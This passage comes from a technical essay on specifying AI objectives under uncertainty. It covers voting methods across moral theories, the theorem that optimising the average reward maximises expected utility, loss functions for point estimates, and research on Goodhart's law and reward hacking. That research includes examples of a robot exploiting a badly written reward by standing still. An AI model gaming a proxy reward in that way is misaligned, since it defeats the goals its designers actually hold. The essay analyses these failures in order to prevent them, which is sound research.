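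Their first method is Nash voting. Each theory has a sub-agent that learns to vote for whatever is best according to that theory. The sub-agents have equal vote budgets for the whole episode, and at each step they spend votes for or against the available actions. The program weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total.

In one experiment the agent could divert the trolley onto a track with a single person on it. The agent always followed the theory with the higher credence, however many people were on the original track, because each sub-agent spent its whole voting budget even when little was at stake. When the agent faced two such problems on one budget, without knowing how many people the second would involve, each sub-agent had a reason to save votes, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

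Another experiment allowed a compromise. The agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian theory values these options at −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological theory values them at −4, −1 and 0. Diverting the trolley is second best under both theories whenever X is above 2, but apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose it. A sub-agent with even slightly more credence behind it could impose its favourite option. When the sub-agents trained without knowing which theory they would face, they sometimes compromised. Ecoffet and Lehman also found that training often failed to reach a stable result.

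Their second method, variance voting, prevents tactical votes. The program divides each theory's value for every action by the typical spread of that theory's values, then adds up the results weighted by credence. In the experiments, this method took account of X and chose the compromise when the two credences were similar. Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent encounters. If they had equalised it separately in each choice between two actions, the gap between the actions would always have been the same size under both theories, and X would have made no difference.

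Variance voting went wrong after the agent gained a "doomsday" action, worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. The agent never chose this action, but in many cases it now did nothing where it would previously have diverted the trolley towards one person.

We can see why by equalising the scales within a single choice where X is 10. Diverting is worth −1 under both theories, while doing nothing is worth −10 under the utilitarian theory and 0 under the deontological one. With only these two actions, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With the doomsday action included, the utilitarian values run from −300 to −1, so the 9-point gap between diverting and doing nothing is 3% of the utilitarian range. The 1-point deontological gap is 10% of the deontological range. The agent now diverts only if its credence in utilitarianism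 is above 77%. Equalising variances instead gives the same threshold.

This kind of problem is hard to avoid. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, a voting rule without randomness must be a dictatorship if it always respects unanimous preferences and adding a losing option never changes its choice. The doomsday action didn't affect Nash voting, and Ecoffet and Lehman speculate that Nash voting can instead violate unanimity. They could have deleted the doomsday action, since both theories rank it last, but they don't see an obvious way to extend this fix to more complex cases.

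Ecoffet and Lehman chose the values in these two-theory toy worlds, so the examples show that the failures are possible but not how common they would be elsewhere. The algebra of variance voting is more general. Once the variances have settled, the agent maximises a weighted sum in which each theory's weight is its credence divided by its spread. Variance voting is therefore a way of averaging, and the exchange rate between theories comes from the options and situations the agent faces.

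### Choices that every theory ranks as worse

Gustafsson's argument against My Favourite Theory also applies to these methods when they rescale separately at each choice. In his example, a new argument has just raised the probability of one theory to 60%. The safe option is worth 4 according to both theories, while the risky option is worth 5 according to the 60% theory and 1 according to the other.

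With range normalisation, the risky option scores 1 on the favoured theory and 0 on the other, and the safe option scores the reverse. The risky option wins by 0.6 to 0.4, whichever theory the argument supports. Variance normalisation picks the same option as range normalisation whenever there are only two options. The Borda rule, which scores an option by how many others it beats minus how many beat it, also picks the risky option. All three rules lead to the plan that is worse in expectation under both theories.

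The choice you face here depends on which theory the argument supports, which may seem contrived. In another version by Gustafsson, a fair coin tossed after you hear the argument determines which theory the risky option suits. The risky option is worth 7 according to that theory and 1 according to the other, and the safe option is always worth 6. Under the same rules, you take the risk whenever the risky option suits the theory you now find more credible. If the argument again raises your credence to 60%, this plan is worth 5.3 on average according to either theory, compared with 6 for always choosing the safe option.

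Someone could question the 60% in these averages, because before hearing the argument you think each theory equally likely to receive support. Using 50% would still make the risky plan worse in the original case, at 3 against 4. But Gustafsson thinks 50% is the wrong figure, because ordinary averaging would also fail a test based on it when the theories are fully comparable.

A more substantial reply is to rescale over a wider set of options than those now available. If we include all possible options, the Borda scores are undefined for most of them, and range normalisation fails for any theory with no best possible option, such as total utilitarianism. If we include all the plans available at the start, range normalisation and the Borda rule recommend playing safe, but your choice then depends partly on options you can no longer reach. Gustafsson finds this implausible and sees no reason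 why the starting point should keep a special status later.

That objection is weaker for someone designing a machine, because she can choose the units when she writes the specification and then keep them fixed.

Keeping the units fixed is also enough to avoid the bad plan. Suppose one point on the second theory is worth k points on the first. If the argument supports the first theory, someone who averages takes the risk only if 0.6 × 1 is more than 0.4 × 3k, so k must be below 0.5. If the argument supports the second, she takes the risk only if 0.6k is more than 0.4 × 3, so k must be above 2. No single k satisfies both conditions. Gustafsson points out that a person who averages never follows a plan that is worse according to every theory if she keeps the same exchange rates throughout, even if those rates are arbitrary.

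He doubts that any exchange rate could be more than arbitrary. One proposal, a variation on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, derives the rates from a person's overall judgements about what to do when she is unsure. If those judgements satisfy the axioms of expected utility and respect agreement among the theories, they imply a set of rates. But many different sets of judgements satisfy the axioms, and the person wanted the theory to guide those judgements in the first place. A designer may be able to tolerate this circularity. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking human experts how they would act in uncertain cases and inferring a common scale from their answers.

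Another proposal is that all moral theories measure value on one universal scale. Gustafsson replies that there could then be two versions of utilitarianism that are identical except that everything matters twice as much on one of them. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both equally, so the split of credence between them would be arbitrary. We should expect this arbitrariness if multiplying a candidate by 2 has the same effect as doubling its probability. He concludes that averaging might still be the best approach to moral uncertainty, unless rationality requires us to be certain of one theory.

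A designer who can't justify an exact exchange rate can still check how much the rate matters. If the right multiplier for the robot's candidates above 45° could be anything from 1/10 to 10, the best specification could be anywhere from 26° to 64°. The 45° specification would still earn at least about 95% of the best possible average, whichever scale is right. In Alice's case, the choice of unit changes the booking, but averaging in the wrong unit leaves her worse off by only $2.15 or 47 minutes.

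## When expected utility means optimising the average reward

Once the designer has chosen a scale, she can calculate an option's value under every candidate reward and average the results. She can also average the candidates first and use the resulting function, the average reward, to score each option. Under certain conditions the two procedures always agree, so she can treat a problem with an uncertain objective as an ordinary problem with a known one.

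### Why the two procedures agree

The proof for tasks with many steps comes from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Suppose a robot follows a policy, which is a fixed rule for what to do in each situation. The policy and the workings of the environment determine how often the robot visits each situation s. Write f(s) for the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. If θ is right and each visit to s earns R(s, θ), the policy is worth

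V(policy, θ) = Σ f(s)·R(s, θ),

where the sum runs over all situations. This value is linear in the reward: if we double every reward, the value doubles, and if we add two reward functions together, their values add up too. To get the expected utility, we average over the prior:

∫ Σ f(s)·R(s, θ) p(θ) dθ = Σ f(s)·[∫ R(s, θ) p(θ) dθ].

We can move the integral inside the sum because f(s) doesn't depend on θ. The square brackets contain the average reward for s, so the right-hand side is what the policy would earn if the average reward were the true objective. This is true of every policy, so the best policy for the average reward also has the highest expected utility. It also has the lowest expected regret, because the choice of policy doesn't affect the best attainable value under θ.

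Ramachandran and Amir claim slightly more than this. They say that the policy minimises the expected loss for any norm, meaning any of a family of ways to combine the losses from every possible starting situation into one number. Their argument only works for a plain sum, or for a single start. Suppose there are two starts and two equally likely objectives. A "concentrated" policy loses 2 from both starts under one objective and nothing under the other. A "spread" policy loses 2 from one start under one objective, and 1.99 from the other start under the other. The spread policy has the lower expected sum, at 1.995 against 2. But if we square the losses, add them and take the square root, the concentrated policy has the lower expected loss, at 1.41 against 1.995.

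*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates the theorem for expected return. It then uses the theorem to show that, under its assumptions and with enough data, a family of algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour leads to the best policy given what the behaviour reveals.

Stuart Armstrong explains the result by saying that probabilities and weights play the same role if the agent will learn nothing more about its objective. An agent that thinks R₁ and R₂ are equally likely to be the right reward function should behave the same way as one that is certain both matter equally, because both agents maximise 0.5·R₁ + 0.5·R₂. The same is true of an agent that gives equal probability to 1.5·R₁ − 0.5·R₂ and 1.5·R₂ − 0.5·R₁, because the average of these is also 0.5·R₁ + 0.5·R₂.

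For the speed-and-care robot with a uniform prior from 0° to 90°, the averages of cos θ and sin θ are both 0.637, so the average reward is 0.637(x + y). This is 0.900 times the 45° candidate, so both have the same best mix. Any other prior over these angles also produces a multiple of a single candidate. The multiplier is the expected earnings of the best specification, and it gets closer to 1 as the designer becomes more certain.

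### Dropping the conditions

The theorem fails if the designer's utility isn't linear in the reward. Suppose θ is either 0° or 90°, with equal probability, and she needs the robot to earn at least 0.8 by the true objective, with no credit for anything less. Optimising the average reward leads to the 45° mix, which earns 0.707 under both candidates, so it never reaches 0.8. Optimising speed alone reaches 0.8 half the time, so she should prefer it to the mix.

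The candidates must also share a scale, and the theorem guarantees only that the average is right for the scale the designer chose. The averages must also be finite.

A less obvious condition is that the way the world works can't depend on which objective is right. Imagine a drinks machine with two buttons. Either the owner wants coffee and the left button makes coffee, or she wants tea and the left button makes tea, and the two cases are equally likely. The right button always makes water. The drink she wants is worth 1 to her, the other hot drink 0 and water 0.6. The average reward is 0.5 for coffee, 0.5 for tea and 0.6 for water, so a robot that maximises it will press the right button. But pressing the left button would be worth 1, because it always makes the drink she wants. In the proof, f(s) now depends on θ, so we can't take it outside the integral.

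If the robot moves to a new building with a known layout, this condition still holds. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the theorem for a given set of dynamics. The designer can use the same average reward in each building, but the best policy may change.

Finally, the proof assumes a policy that doesn't respond to new evidence about θ. If the robot can learn more about θ before it acts, the average reward may no longer be enough.

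### Averages that match no candidate

The average reward doesn't usually look like one of the candidates. Suppose a robot has to park somewhere in a 100-metre corridor. Candidate θ is worth 1 if the robot parks within 5 metres of the point θ and 0 otherwise, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere in the corridor. Although every candidate jumps between 0 and 1, the average is 0.1 at every point more than 5 metres from the ends and falls gradually to 0.05 at the ends. A robot maximising the average has no reason to prefer one spot in the middle 90 metres to another, which is correct, since each has a one in ten chance of being close enough to θ.

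If the robot can keep driving, the designer has to make sure the average keeps any limit on how often each candidate gives a reward. Suppose each candidate gives a reward of 1 the first time the robot comes within 5 metres of θ, and nothing after that. The average then rewards covering new ground, and a robot that drives the whole length of the corridor gets 1 under every candidate. If she instead wrote "0.1 for every minute in the middle of the corridor", the robot could collect the reward by standing still, because that function leaves out the limit of one reward per candidate.

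Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), object to averaging when the candidate rewards are inferred from watching an expert. Their example is a chain of five situations with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always goes to the left end. The expert always takes the first action, which is optimal. But a robot that observes this and optimises the average reward would take the other action at the left end and stay there. If it optimised the most probable reward (the mode) instead, it would behave as the expert does.

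They blame the fact that the average includes reward functions under which the expert's behaviour would have been a mistake. But those functions have positive probability only because the model assumes experts sometimes make mistakes, so a designer who believes the model has a reason to depart from the demonstration. If she is certain the expert doesn't make mistakes, she should give those functions probability zero, and the problem disappears. Choi and Kim show that a reward function makes a given behaviour optimal exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Any average of such functions satisfies them too, so the expert's behaviour would also be optimal for the average.

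Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates in simulated grids. With the same prior and model of the expert, the policy for the mode lost 0.16 of value in one setting and the policy for the average lost 2.21. In another setting, the losses were 0.77 and 0.90. However, the simulated experts were optimal while the model allowed for mistakes, and the averages were estimated from random samples. These results are a good reason to check the model and the sampling, but they don't contradict the theorem.

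### Choosing an option that is certainly not the best

An option can also have the highest average without being the best under any candidate. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) quotes a well-known case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, and Jill can't find out which is which. Jackson thinks it's clear that she should prescribe A, even though she knows that another drug would be better.

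Suppose a cure is worth 1, relief 0.8 and death −100, and treat relief from A as certain.

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Drug B | 1 | −100 | −49.5 |
| Drug C | −100 | 1 | −49.5 |

If Jill chose the drug most likely to be best, she would give B or C, since each has a 50% chance of being best and A has none. She is uncertain about medicine rather than about what is good, but the calculation is the same for a designer with two candidate objectives.

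Not everyone accepts Jackson's conclusion. Mason reports that Fred Feldman discusses a case with the same structure and insists that the right act is the one that would in fact be best. Others say that "ought" has several senses. For example, if Jill later discovers that B was the cure, she might say that B would have been the right choice, while her patient says that she was right to play safe. I think the disagreement matters less to a designer than it seems to, because Jill can't follow the instruction "give the drug that is in fact the cure".

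Mason also discusses a case by Holly Smith that challenges Jackson's view. A doctor, Harry, must choose between three risky treatments. He doesn't know the probabilities, only that the worst outcomes are losing the use of a foot, the left hand or the right hand, and that losing the use of the foot would be the least bad. A colleague tells him that the treatment that risks the foot doesn't have the best prospects. It may still seem sensible for Harry to choose it, since he can't tell which of the other two is better. Mason replies that the example doesn't work if the best prospects depend on Harry's own beliefs, because the colleague is then only reporting what would be best given the colleague's information. The designer can give the same reply, because the average reward depends on her own prior.

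### When averaging hedges and when it goes all in

Drug A has the highest average because it does fairly well in both cases. But if relief were worth only 0.4, and the wrong drug did nothing instead of killing the patient, B and C would each average 0.5, and Jill should gamble on one of them. Averaging favours a compromise only if the compromise is good enough under the different candidates.

For the robot, this depends on the shape of the feasible set. On the quarter-disc, an equal mix has 0.707 of each good, or 1.414 in total, while a specialised robot has only 1. Suppose instead that x + y can be at most 1, so that each unit of care costs a full unit of speed. Suppose also that the prior is uniform from 0° to 80°, which tilts it slightly towards speed. The averages of cos θ and sin θ are now 0.705 and 0.592, so the average reward is

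0.705x + 0.592y.

Along the flat edge, where x + y = 1, replacing care with speed is always worthwhile, however little care is left. The robot therefore makes only speed and earns 0.705 on average. An equal split would earn 0.649. With the same prior on the quarter-disc, the robot chooses the mix at 40°, with 0.766 of speed and 0.643 of care, and earns 0.921. (Under the new limit, the candidates no longer all have a best value of 1. If we rescale them so that they do, all speed still beats all care, by 0.800 to 0.686.)

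The flat edge also makes the choice very sensitive to the prior. If the prior is uniform from 0° to 90°, all the mixes on the edge tie. If it runs from 0° to 89°, the robot makes only speed, and if it runs from 1° to 90°, it makes only care. On the quarter-disc, either change would move the best mix by half a degree.

Diminishing returns can make the robot compromise again. Suppose each candidate reward function has the form √x·cos θ + √y·sin θ, so that the first units of speed and care matter most. The theorem still applies, because it requires value to be linear in the reward function, not in the amounts of speed and care. With the prior from 0° to 80° and x + y at most 1, the robot now chooses 0.587 of speed and 0.413 of care. Its expected value is 0.921 again, because taking square roots maps the flat edge x + y = 1 onto the rim of the quarter-disc.

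An option that serves several candidate objectives can have a similar effect, as Armstrong shows in *When Goodharting is optimal*. A robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to an objective that gives a reward of 1 for each turn in a left-hand square, and 49.9% to one that gives the same reward for a right-hand square. With only these two squares, it goes left and stays there. Armstrong then adds a square that gives 0.7 under the "left" objective and 0.5 under the "right" one, and another with these rewards swapped. The left-hand square averages 0.501 per turn, but the first new square averages 0.600, so the robot goes there. If the new squares instead give 1.5 under one objective and −0.1 under the other, the robot chooses the one that gives 1.5 under "left", even though this is slightly harmful if "right" is true.

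### Is going all in a mistake?

It feels wrong for a robot to ignore an objective that has a 49.9% chance of being right. This worry is related to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In machine learning, the measure is often a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one.

Armstrong argues that following only the more probable objective can be optimal, and that someone who held either objective would support it. Suppose someone cares only about the right-hand square. She knows that the robot is unsure between her objective and one that conflicts with it completely, but not which of the two it will consider more probable. If the robot follows the more probable one, she has an even chance of getting everything she wants, or half of the possible reward on average. If it walks back and forth, spending a single turn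 at each end, it wastes turns in the square between them and she gets only a quarter. So she would agree to the plan in advance, and object only after finding out that hers was the less probable objective. But the robot could also divide its time into two long blocks, one at each end, which would waste almost no turns. By this argument, then, following one objective is only slightly better than sharing time between the two.

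Armstrong argues that people still fear this kind of result because they know things about their objectives that they have left out of the calculation. They may know that they value both friendship and fun, and that a world with twice as much of one and none of the other would be much worse. If so, they should include diminishing returns in the candidates. Even very mild diminishing returns make his robot keep going back to both squares, provided that it discounts later rewards. People may also suspect that their true objective is complicated, while their prior favours simple functions. Or some candidates may be much easier to satisfy than others, so the robot puts all its effort into the easy ones. Armstrong would fix this by normalising the candidates.

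Armstrong concludes that we shouldn't be too afraid of Goodhart's law if the robot uses the average rather than the single most probable candidate and the designer has avoided these omissions. He thinks the hardest part is making sure the true objective is among the candidates and has a fair share of the probability. A commenter adds that the rate of diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that candidates whose returns diminish slowly will probably dominate the average. The reply is to normalise those too, but this brings back the problem of choosing a scale.

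So the argument supports optimising the average reward under a prior that the designer really believes, but it doesn't show that an arbitrary proxy is safe. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested imperfect proxies in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated a true reward function and a second random one, then blended the two to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, from nearly random behaviour to the best possible policy. The environments included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, random tasks with up to 512 states, and branching trees. Of the 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a Goodhart drop, in which the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

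Their explanation is geometric. If we describe each policy by its visit counts, the feasible policies form a shape with flat faces and corners, and a reward function is a direction in that space. An optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then moves along the face towards a corner. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, the true reward must rise at first, but it can fall once the optimiser is moving along the face.

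The robot limited to x + y at most 1 is an example. If it starts from rest and optimises the average reward for the prior from 0° to 80°, which points in the direction of 40°, it reaches the edge at 0.544 of speed and 0.456 of care, then slides to all speed. If the true θ is 60°, its true value rises from 0 to 0.667 and then falls to 0.5. The slide lowers the true value whenever θ is above 45°, which has a probability of 44%, but it raises the expected true value over the whole prior from 0.654 to 0.705. Full optimisation can therefore be the best choice in expectation even when Goodhart drops are frequent. The 19.3% figure doesn't refute Armstrong, particularly since the proxies in the experiment were blends with a random function rather than averages of someone's beliefs.

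Karwowski and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping early. The designer supplies an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and the optimiser stops once the proxy is rising too slowly to guarantee that the true reward is still rising. The guarantee fails if this limit is too small. The rule prevented every drop in the true reward in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend it mainly where avoiding Goodhart drops is essential. With a limit of 40°, the rule would stop our robot as soon as it reached the edge, which lowers expected earnings by 0.051 but raises the worst case from 0.174 to 0.544.

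A stricter standard would require that a better proxy score never mean a worse true score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), call such a proxy unhackable. They prove that if all policies are allowed, including ones that choose at random, a proxy can be unhackable only when the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. An average reward will almost never meet this standard for every candidate. But failing it means only that the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and Jill's reasonable ranking of the three drugs fails it too.

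### Later work on imperfect proxies

Later work examines the size of the proxy's errors more closely. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the gap between proxy and true value follows a normal distribution, but a possibly strong one when extreme gaps are more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that, in many such cases, optimising the proxy to the limit yields no more true value than not optimising at all. In other cases, the true value grows without limit despite the errors.

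The strength of the optimiser also matters. In their work on consequentialist objectives, Marklund and colleagues show that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough and a further condition holds, then even with a small amount of information, some proxy leads to better results than today's. That result assumes a limit on how much the designer can communicate, whereas in the average-reward theorem she can specify the whole average exactly.

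A proxy can also fail because conditions change. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature. The two may be correlated in the training data but not in use, and optimisation then favours outputs with a lot of the spurious feature. In a simple example with two possible outputs, training on this reward lowers the share of acceptable results, even though the reward looked accurate beforehand. A designer who thinks this could happen should include candidate rewards that give the spurious feature no value. The average reward will then give the feature less weight, so an optimiser will gain less by increasing it.

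Some engineers already average reward models, although not quite in the way the theorem describes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites work by Ramé and colleagues, who average the parameters of several learned reward models and report less reward hacking on held-out tests. If a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, averaging the weights gives exactly the average reward. A neural network's output isn't linear in its parameters, so averaging them at best approximates the average reward. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the models share.

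## How the cost of a near miss changes the best choice

Sometimes a designer can't give a robot the whole average reward and can only set a single number, such as the weight on care when speed has a weight of 1. She then faces the same problem as a statistician who has to report one estimate of an unknown quantity. She chooses a value a, the right value is θ, and her loss depends on how far apart they are. For the speed-and-care robot, where the number is an angle, a miss of d gives a loss of 1 − cos d.

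Sosa and colleagues think the loss function should reflect the goals of the application. But people find it hard to put a number on how bad each error would be, so most analyses use one of a few standard functions. These usually give reasonable answers when beliefs are symmetric with a single peak, but their answers can differ a lot when beliefs are lopsided.

### Squared, absolute and all-or-nothing costs

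Suppose the designer's beliefs about the weight on care, w, are log-normal, which means that the logarithm of w follows a normal distribution, here with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is

p(w) = exp(−(ln w)²/2) / (w√(2π)).

She thinks w is as likely to be above 2 as below 1/2, and she gives a 5% chance to weights above 5.2.

If the cost is the square of the miss, then for any choice a,

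E[(a − w)²] = (a − mean)² + variance.

The variance doesn't depend on a, so the best choice is the mean, which is e^½ = 1.65.

If the cost is the absolute size of the miss, raising a by a tiny amount increases the cost by that amount when w is below a and reduces it by the same amount when w is above a. Raising a therefore lowers the expected cost as long as w is more likely to be above a than below it, so the best choice is the median of w, which is 1.

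The third cost is all-or-nothing with a tolerance t, as in the earlier discussion of the mode, so the designer wants the band from a − t to a + t that contains the most probability. The density must be equal at both ends of the best band, because otherwise she could gain by shifting the band towards the denser end. For this log-normal, the density depends only on the size of ln w + 1, so the two ends must satisfy ln(a − t) + 1 = −(ln(a + t) + 1). This simplifies to

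a = √(e⁻² + t²).

As the tolerance t shrinks to zero, the best choice a approaches the mode, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. (The density has a single peak, so the failure that Bassett and Deride found can't happen here.) The best choice is 0.38 with a tolerance of 0.1, but it rises to 1.07 with a tolerance of 1 and to 2.03, which is higher than the mean, with a tolerance of 2. So under an all-or-nothing cost, the best choice is close to the mode only if the tolerance is narrow compared with the spread of the designer's beliefs.

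| Weight chosen | Expected squared cost | Expected absolute cost | Chance of being within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 (mean) | 4.67 | 1.26 | 4.3% |
| 1 (median) | 5.09 | 1.13 | 8.0% |
| 0.37 (mode) | 6.31 | 1.32 | 13.0% |

The mean is highest because squared cost penalizes large misses so heavily. If the right weight is 5, the squared cost is 16 for a choice of 1 and about 11 for a choice of 1.65. The tolerance rule treats both as equal misses.

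An advantage of the median, as Sosa and colleagues point out, is that it doesn't depend on the label. The mean and the mode both do. Suppose the designer gives care a weight of 1 and sets the weight on speed instead, which is 1/w. Her beliefs about 1/w follow the same log-normal distribution as her beliefs about w, so the weight on speed also has a mean of 1.65 and a median of 1. Converted back to a weight on care, the mean has moved from 1.65 to 0.61, while the median is still 1. The mean moves because squaring a miss in w gives a different cost from squaring a miss in 1/w. To use the mean, the designer therefore has to know which of the two costs she faces, if either.

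Another problem with the mode is that its value for one unknown parameter can depend on whether the designer includes the others. Suppose she spreads 30% of her probability evenly over a small square where both parameters are between 0 and 0.1. She spreads the other 70% evenly over a strip where the first is between 1 and 1.2 and the second is between 0 and 1. The joint density is 30 on the square and 3.5 on the strip, so the mode puts the first parameter below 0.1. If she ignores the second parameter, the density of the first is 3 below 0.1 and 3.5 between 1 and 1.2, so the mode is now between 1 and 1.2. The mean of the first parameter is the same either way.

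Errors in one direction can also be worse than equal errors in the other. Suppose each unit of excess weight on care is three times as bad as each unit of missing weight. By the same argument as for the median, the designer should set a so that there is a one in four chance that w is below it. For the log-normal, this gives a weight of 0.51.

### Costs that level off

Squared and absolute costs keep growing however large the miss. In many cases, though, a bad enough miss ruins the result completely and a larger one can't make it any worse. A simple cost with this shape is

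1 − exp(−d²/2s²),

where d is the size of the miss and s sets how quickly the cost levels off. A miss of s costs 0.39, a miss of 2s costs 0.86 and a miss of 3s costs 0.99. I'll call 1 minus the cost the score.

Suppose the designer's beliefs about a parameter form two equally likely clusters, centred at −3 and +3, each normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the cost is the square of the error, she should choose the midpoint, 0, even though she thinks the true value is unlikely to be near it. The expected cost there is 9 + 1 = 10. At the centre of a cluster, it is 1 if she picked the right cluster and 36 + 1 = 37 if she didn't, for an average of 19.

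For the levelling cost, the expected score against a single normal cluster with centre m and standard deviation 1 is

s/√(s² + 1) · exp(−(a − m)²/(2(s² + 1))).

Averaging this over the two clusters gives the following results. The last column is the choice with the highest expected score.

| s | Score at the midpoint | Score at a cluster centre | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0 |
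| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.11 or −2.11 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 2.80 or −2.80 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 3.00 or −3.00 |

The midpoint stops being the best choice when s falls below √8, or about 2.83. Each cluster contributes a bell-shaped curve to the expected score, centred on the cluster, with variance V = s² + 1. At the midpoint, the second derivative of each curve has the same sign as 9/V − 1. If V is above 9, the second derivative is negative and the sum of the curves has a single peak at 0. If V is below 9, which happens when s is below √8, the midpoint is the bottom of a dip between two peaks. As s decreases from √8, the best choices move away from the midpoint quickly, to ±0.69 at s = 2.8 and ±2.11 at s = 2.5.

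To see why, we can ignore the spread within each cluster and consider what happens when the designer moves from the midpoint to +3. Her miss shrinks from 3 to 0 if +3 is right and grows from 3 to 6 if −3 is right. With squared cost, the move lowers her cost by 9 in the first case and raises it by 27 in the second. When s is 4, it lowers her cost by 0.25 or raises it by 0.43, so she should still stay at the midpoint. But when s is 1, a miss of 3 already has a cost of 0.99, so moving lowers her cost by 0.99 if she's right and raises it by only 0.01 if she's wrong.

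The levelling cost gets steeper up to a miss of s and flatter after that. If the clusters had no spread, the midpoint would become the best choice at s = 3, where each cluster is exactly s away from it. The spread smooths the expected cost as if s were √(s² + 1), so the switch comes at a slightly lower s. For clusters at −D and +D with standard deviation σ, the midpoint is best whenever s² is at least D² − σ².

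The levelling cost also connects the earlier rules. When s is very large, the cost of almost every plausible miss is close to d²/2s², so the best choice is close to the mean. When s is very small, only near hits have a cost noticeably below the maximum, so the best choice is near a mode.

Statisticians have studied bounded costs like this one for decades. In *A Class of Utility Functions*, Lindley (1976) looked for realistic utility functions that "match" a person's beliefs mathematically. His functions have the algebraic form of a probability density without the constant that makes it integrate to one, as Houlding, Coolen and Bolger explain in *A Conjugate Class of Utility Functions for Sequential Decision Problems*. Multiplying such a function by a matching density gives another function of the same family, so the expected utility has an exact formula. The score exp(−d²/2s²) belongs to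 this class when beliefs are normal, so the two-cluster example needed no numerical integration.

However, an exact formula isn't evidence that someone's costs have that shape. Houlding and colleagues point out that a utility function matching the beliefs is easy to find, but useless unless it is also a reasonable model of what the person wants. They found little work developing Lindley's idea after the 1970s. They also show that his formula doesn't hold in general for problems with two or more decisions in a row, where the first result affects the second decision.

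Another bounded cost is the square of the miss, capped at a fixed value. Brown (1992) used it in *An Information Inequality for the Bayes Risk under Truncated Squared Error Loss* to give new proofs of some classical results about large samples.

### Sudden jumps in the best choice

When s is 1, the two clusters are equally good choices, so a slight change in the designer's beliefs determines which is better. She should choose about +3 if she gives the upper cluster a probability of 51%, and about −3 if she gives it 49%. With squared cost, the same change would only move her choice from 0.06 to −0.06.

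The best choice can jump even when beliefs have only one peak. *Divergence of choices despite similarity of characteristics* (Bonanno and Zeeman, 1988) gives an example based on work by Smith, Harrison and Zeeman from 1981. Several people forecast a stock price and share the same lopsided beliefs about it. A forecast within a small distance β of the price wins a prize, one that misses by more than a large distance γ incurs a fine, and anything in between earns nothing. The forecasters differ only in how much they care about the prize compared with the fine.

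Write α for the relative importance of the prize, from 0 to 1. After rescaling, the expected cost of a forecast x is

1 − α·P(miss at most β) − (1 − α)·P(miss at most γ).

Someone who cares only about the prize should forecast near the mode, and someone who cares only about the fine should forecast near the mean, if γ is about twice the standard deviation. The best forecast for someone who cares about both isn't always in between, because the expected cost can have two low points, one near the mean and one near the mode. As α increases, the one near the mode can become the lower of the two. In Bonanno and Zeeman's worked example, the mode is 0.5, the mean is about 1.6, β is 0.1 and γ is 2. As α passes 0.52, the best forecast jumps from about 2.0 to about 0.5, skipping the values in between.

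In the second example, the payoff drops sharply on one side only. A firm will hire a worker if the salary he asks for is below a secret limit somewhere between 0 and 1. If he asks for slightly too much, he gets nothing. In one version, the more pessimistic a worker is about the limit, the less he should ask for, until the best request has fallen from 1/2 to 1/6. At that point, asking for 1/6 gives him an even chance of a job and asking for 1/2 gives him a one in six chance, so both are worth 1/12 on average. A slightly more pessimistic worker should go back to asking for 1/2, because the chance of getting 1/6 has fallen too far to make it the better request.

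Bonanno and Zeeman analyse these jumps with catastrophe theory, which classifies how the maximum or minimum of a smooth function can change suddenly as its parameters change gradually. They use a theorem of René Thom's to show that small changes to the model don't remove the jumps. Smith (1979), in *Mixture catastrophes and Bayes decision theory*, applied the same theory to mixtures of symmetric expected costs, such as the two-cluster problem. According to *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics*, catastrophe theory never gained a lasting following in economics, but we can check the jumps here with ordinary algebra.

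Lopsided beliefs don't always lead to a jump. With the prize and the fine, Bonanno and Zeeman say it can happen for log-normal beliefs but never for the gamma distribution, which is also lopsided with a long right tail. A designer who has only a rough idea of her density may not know whether her problem has a jump. She could test this by changing her probabilities and costs slightly and seeing whether the best choice moves far. If it does, the two choices have almost the same expected cost where the switch happens, so choosing the wrong one there adds little expected cost.

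### Which shape do real objectives have?

If the robot's earnings vary smoothly with the number the designer sets, the regret is roughly squared for small misses. The earnings are highest when a = θ, so their slope there is zero, and the first term left in a Taylor expansion is

regret ≈ ½·k·(a − θ)²,

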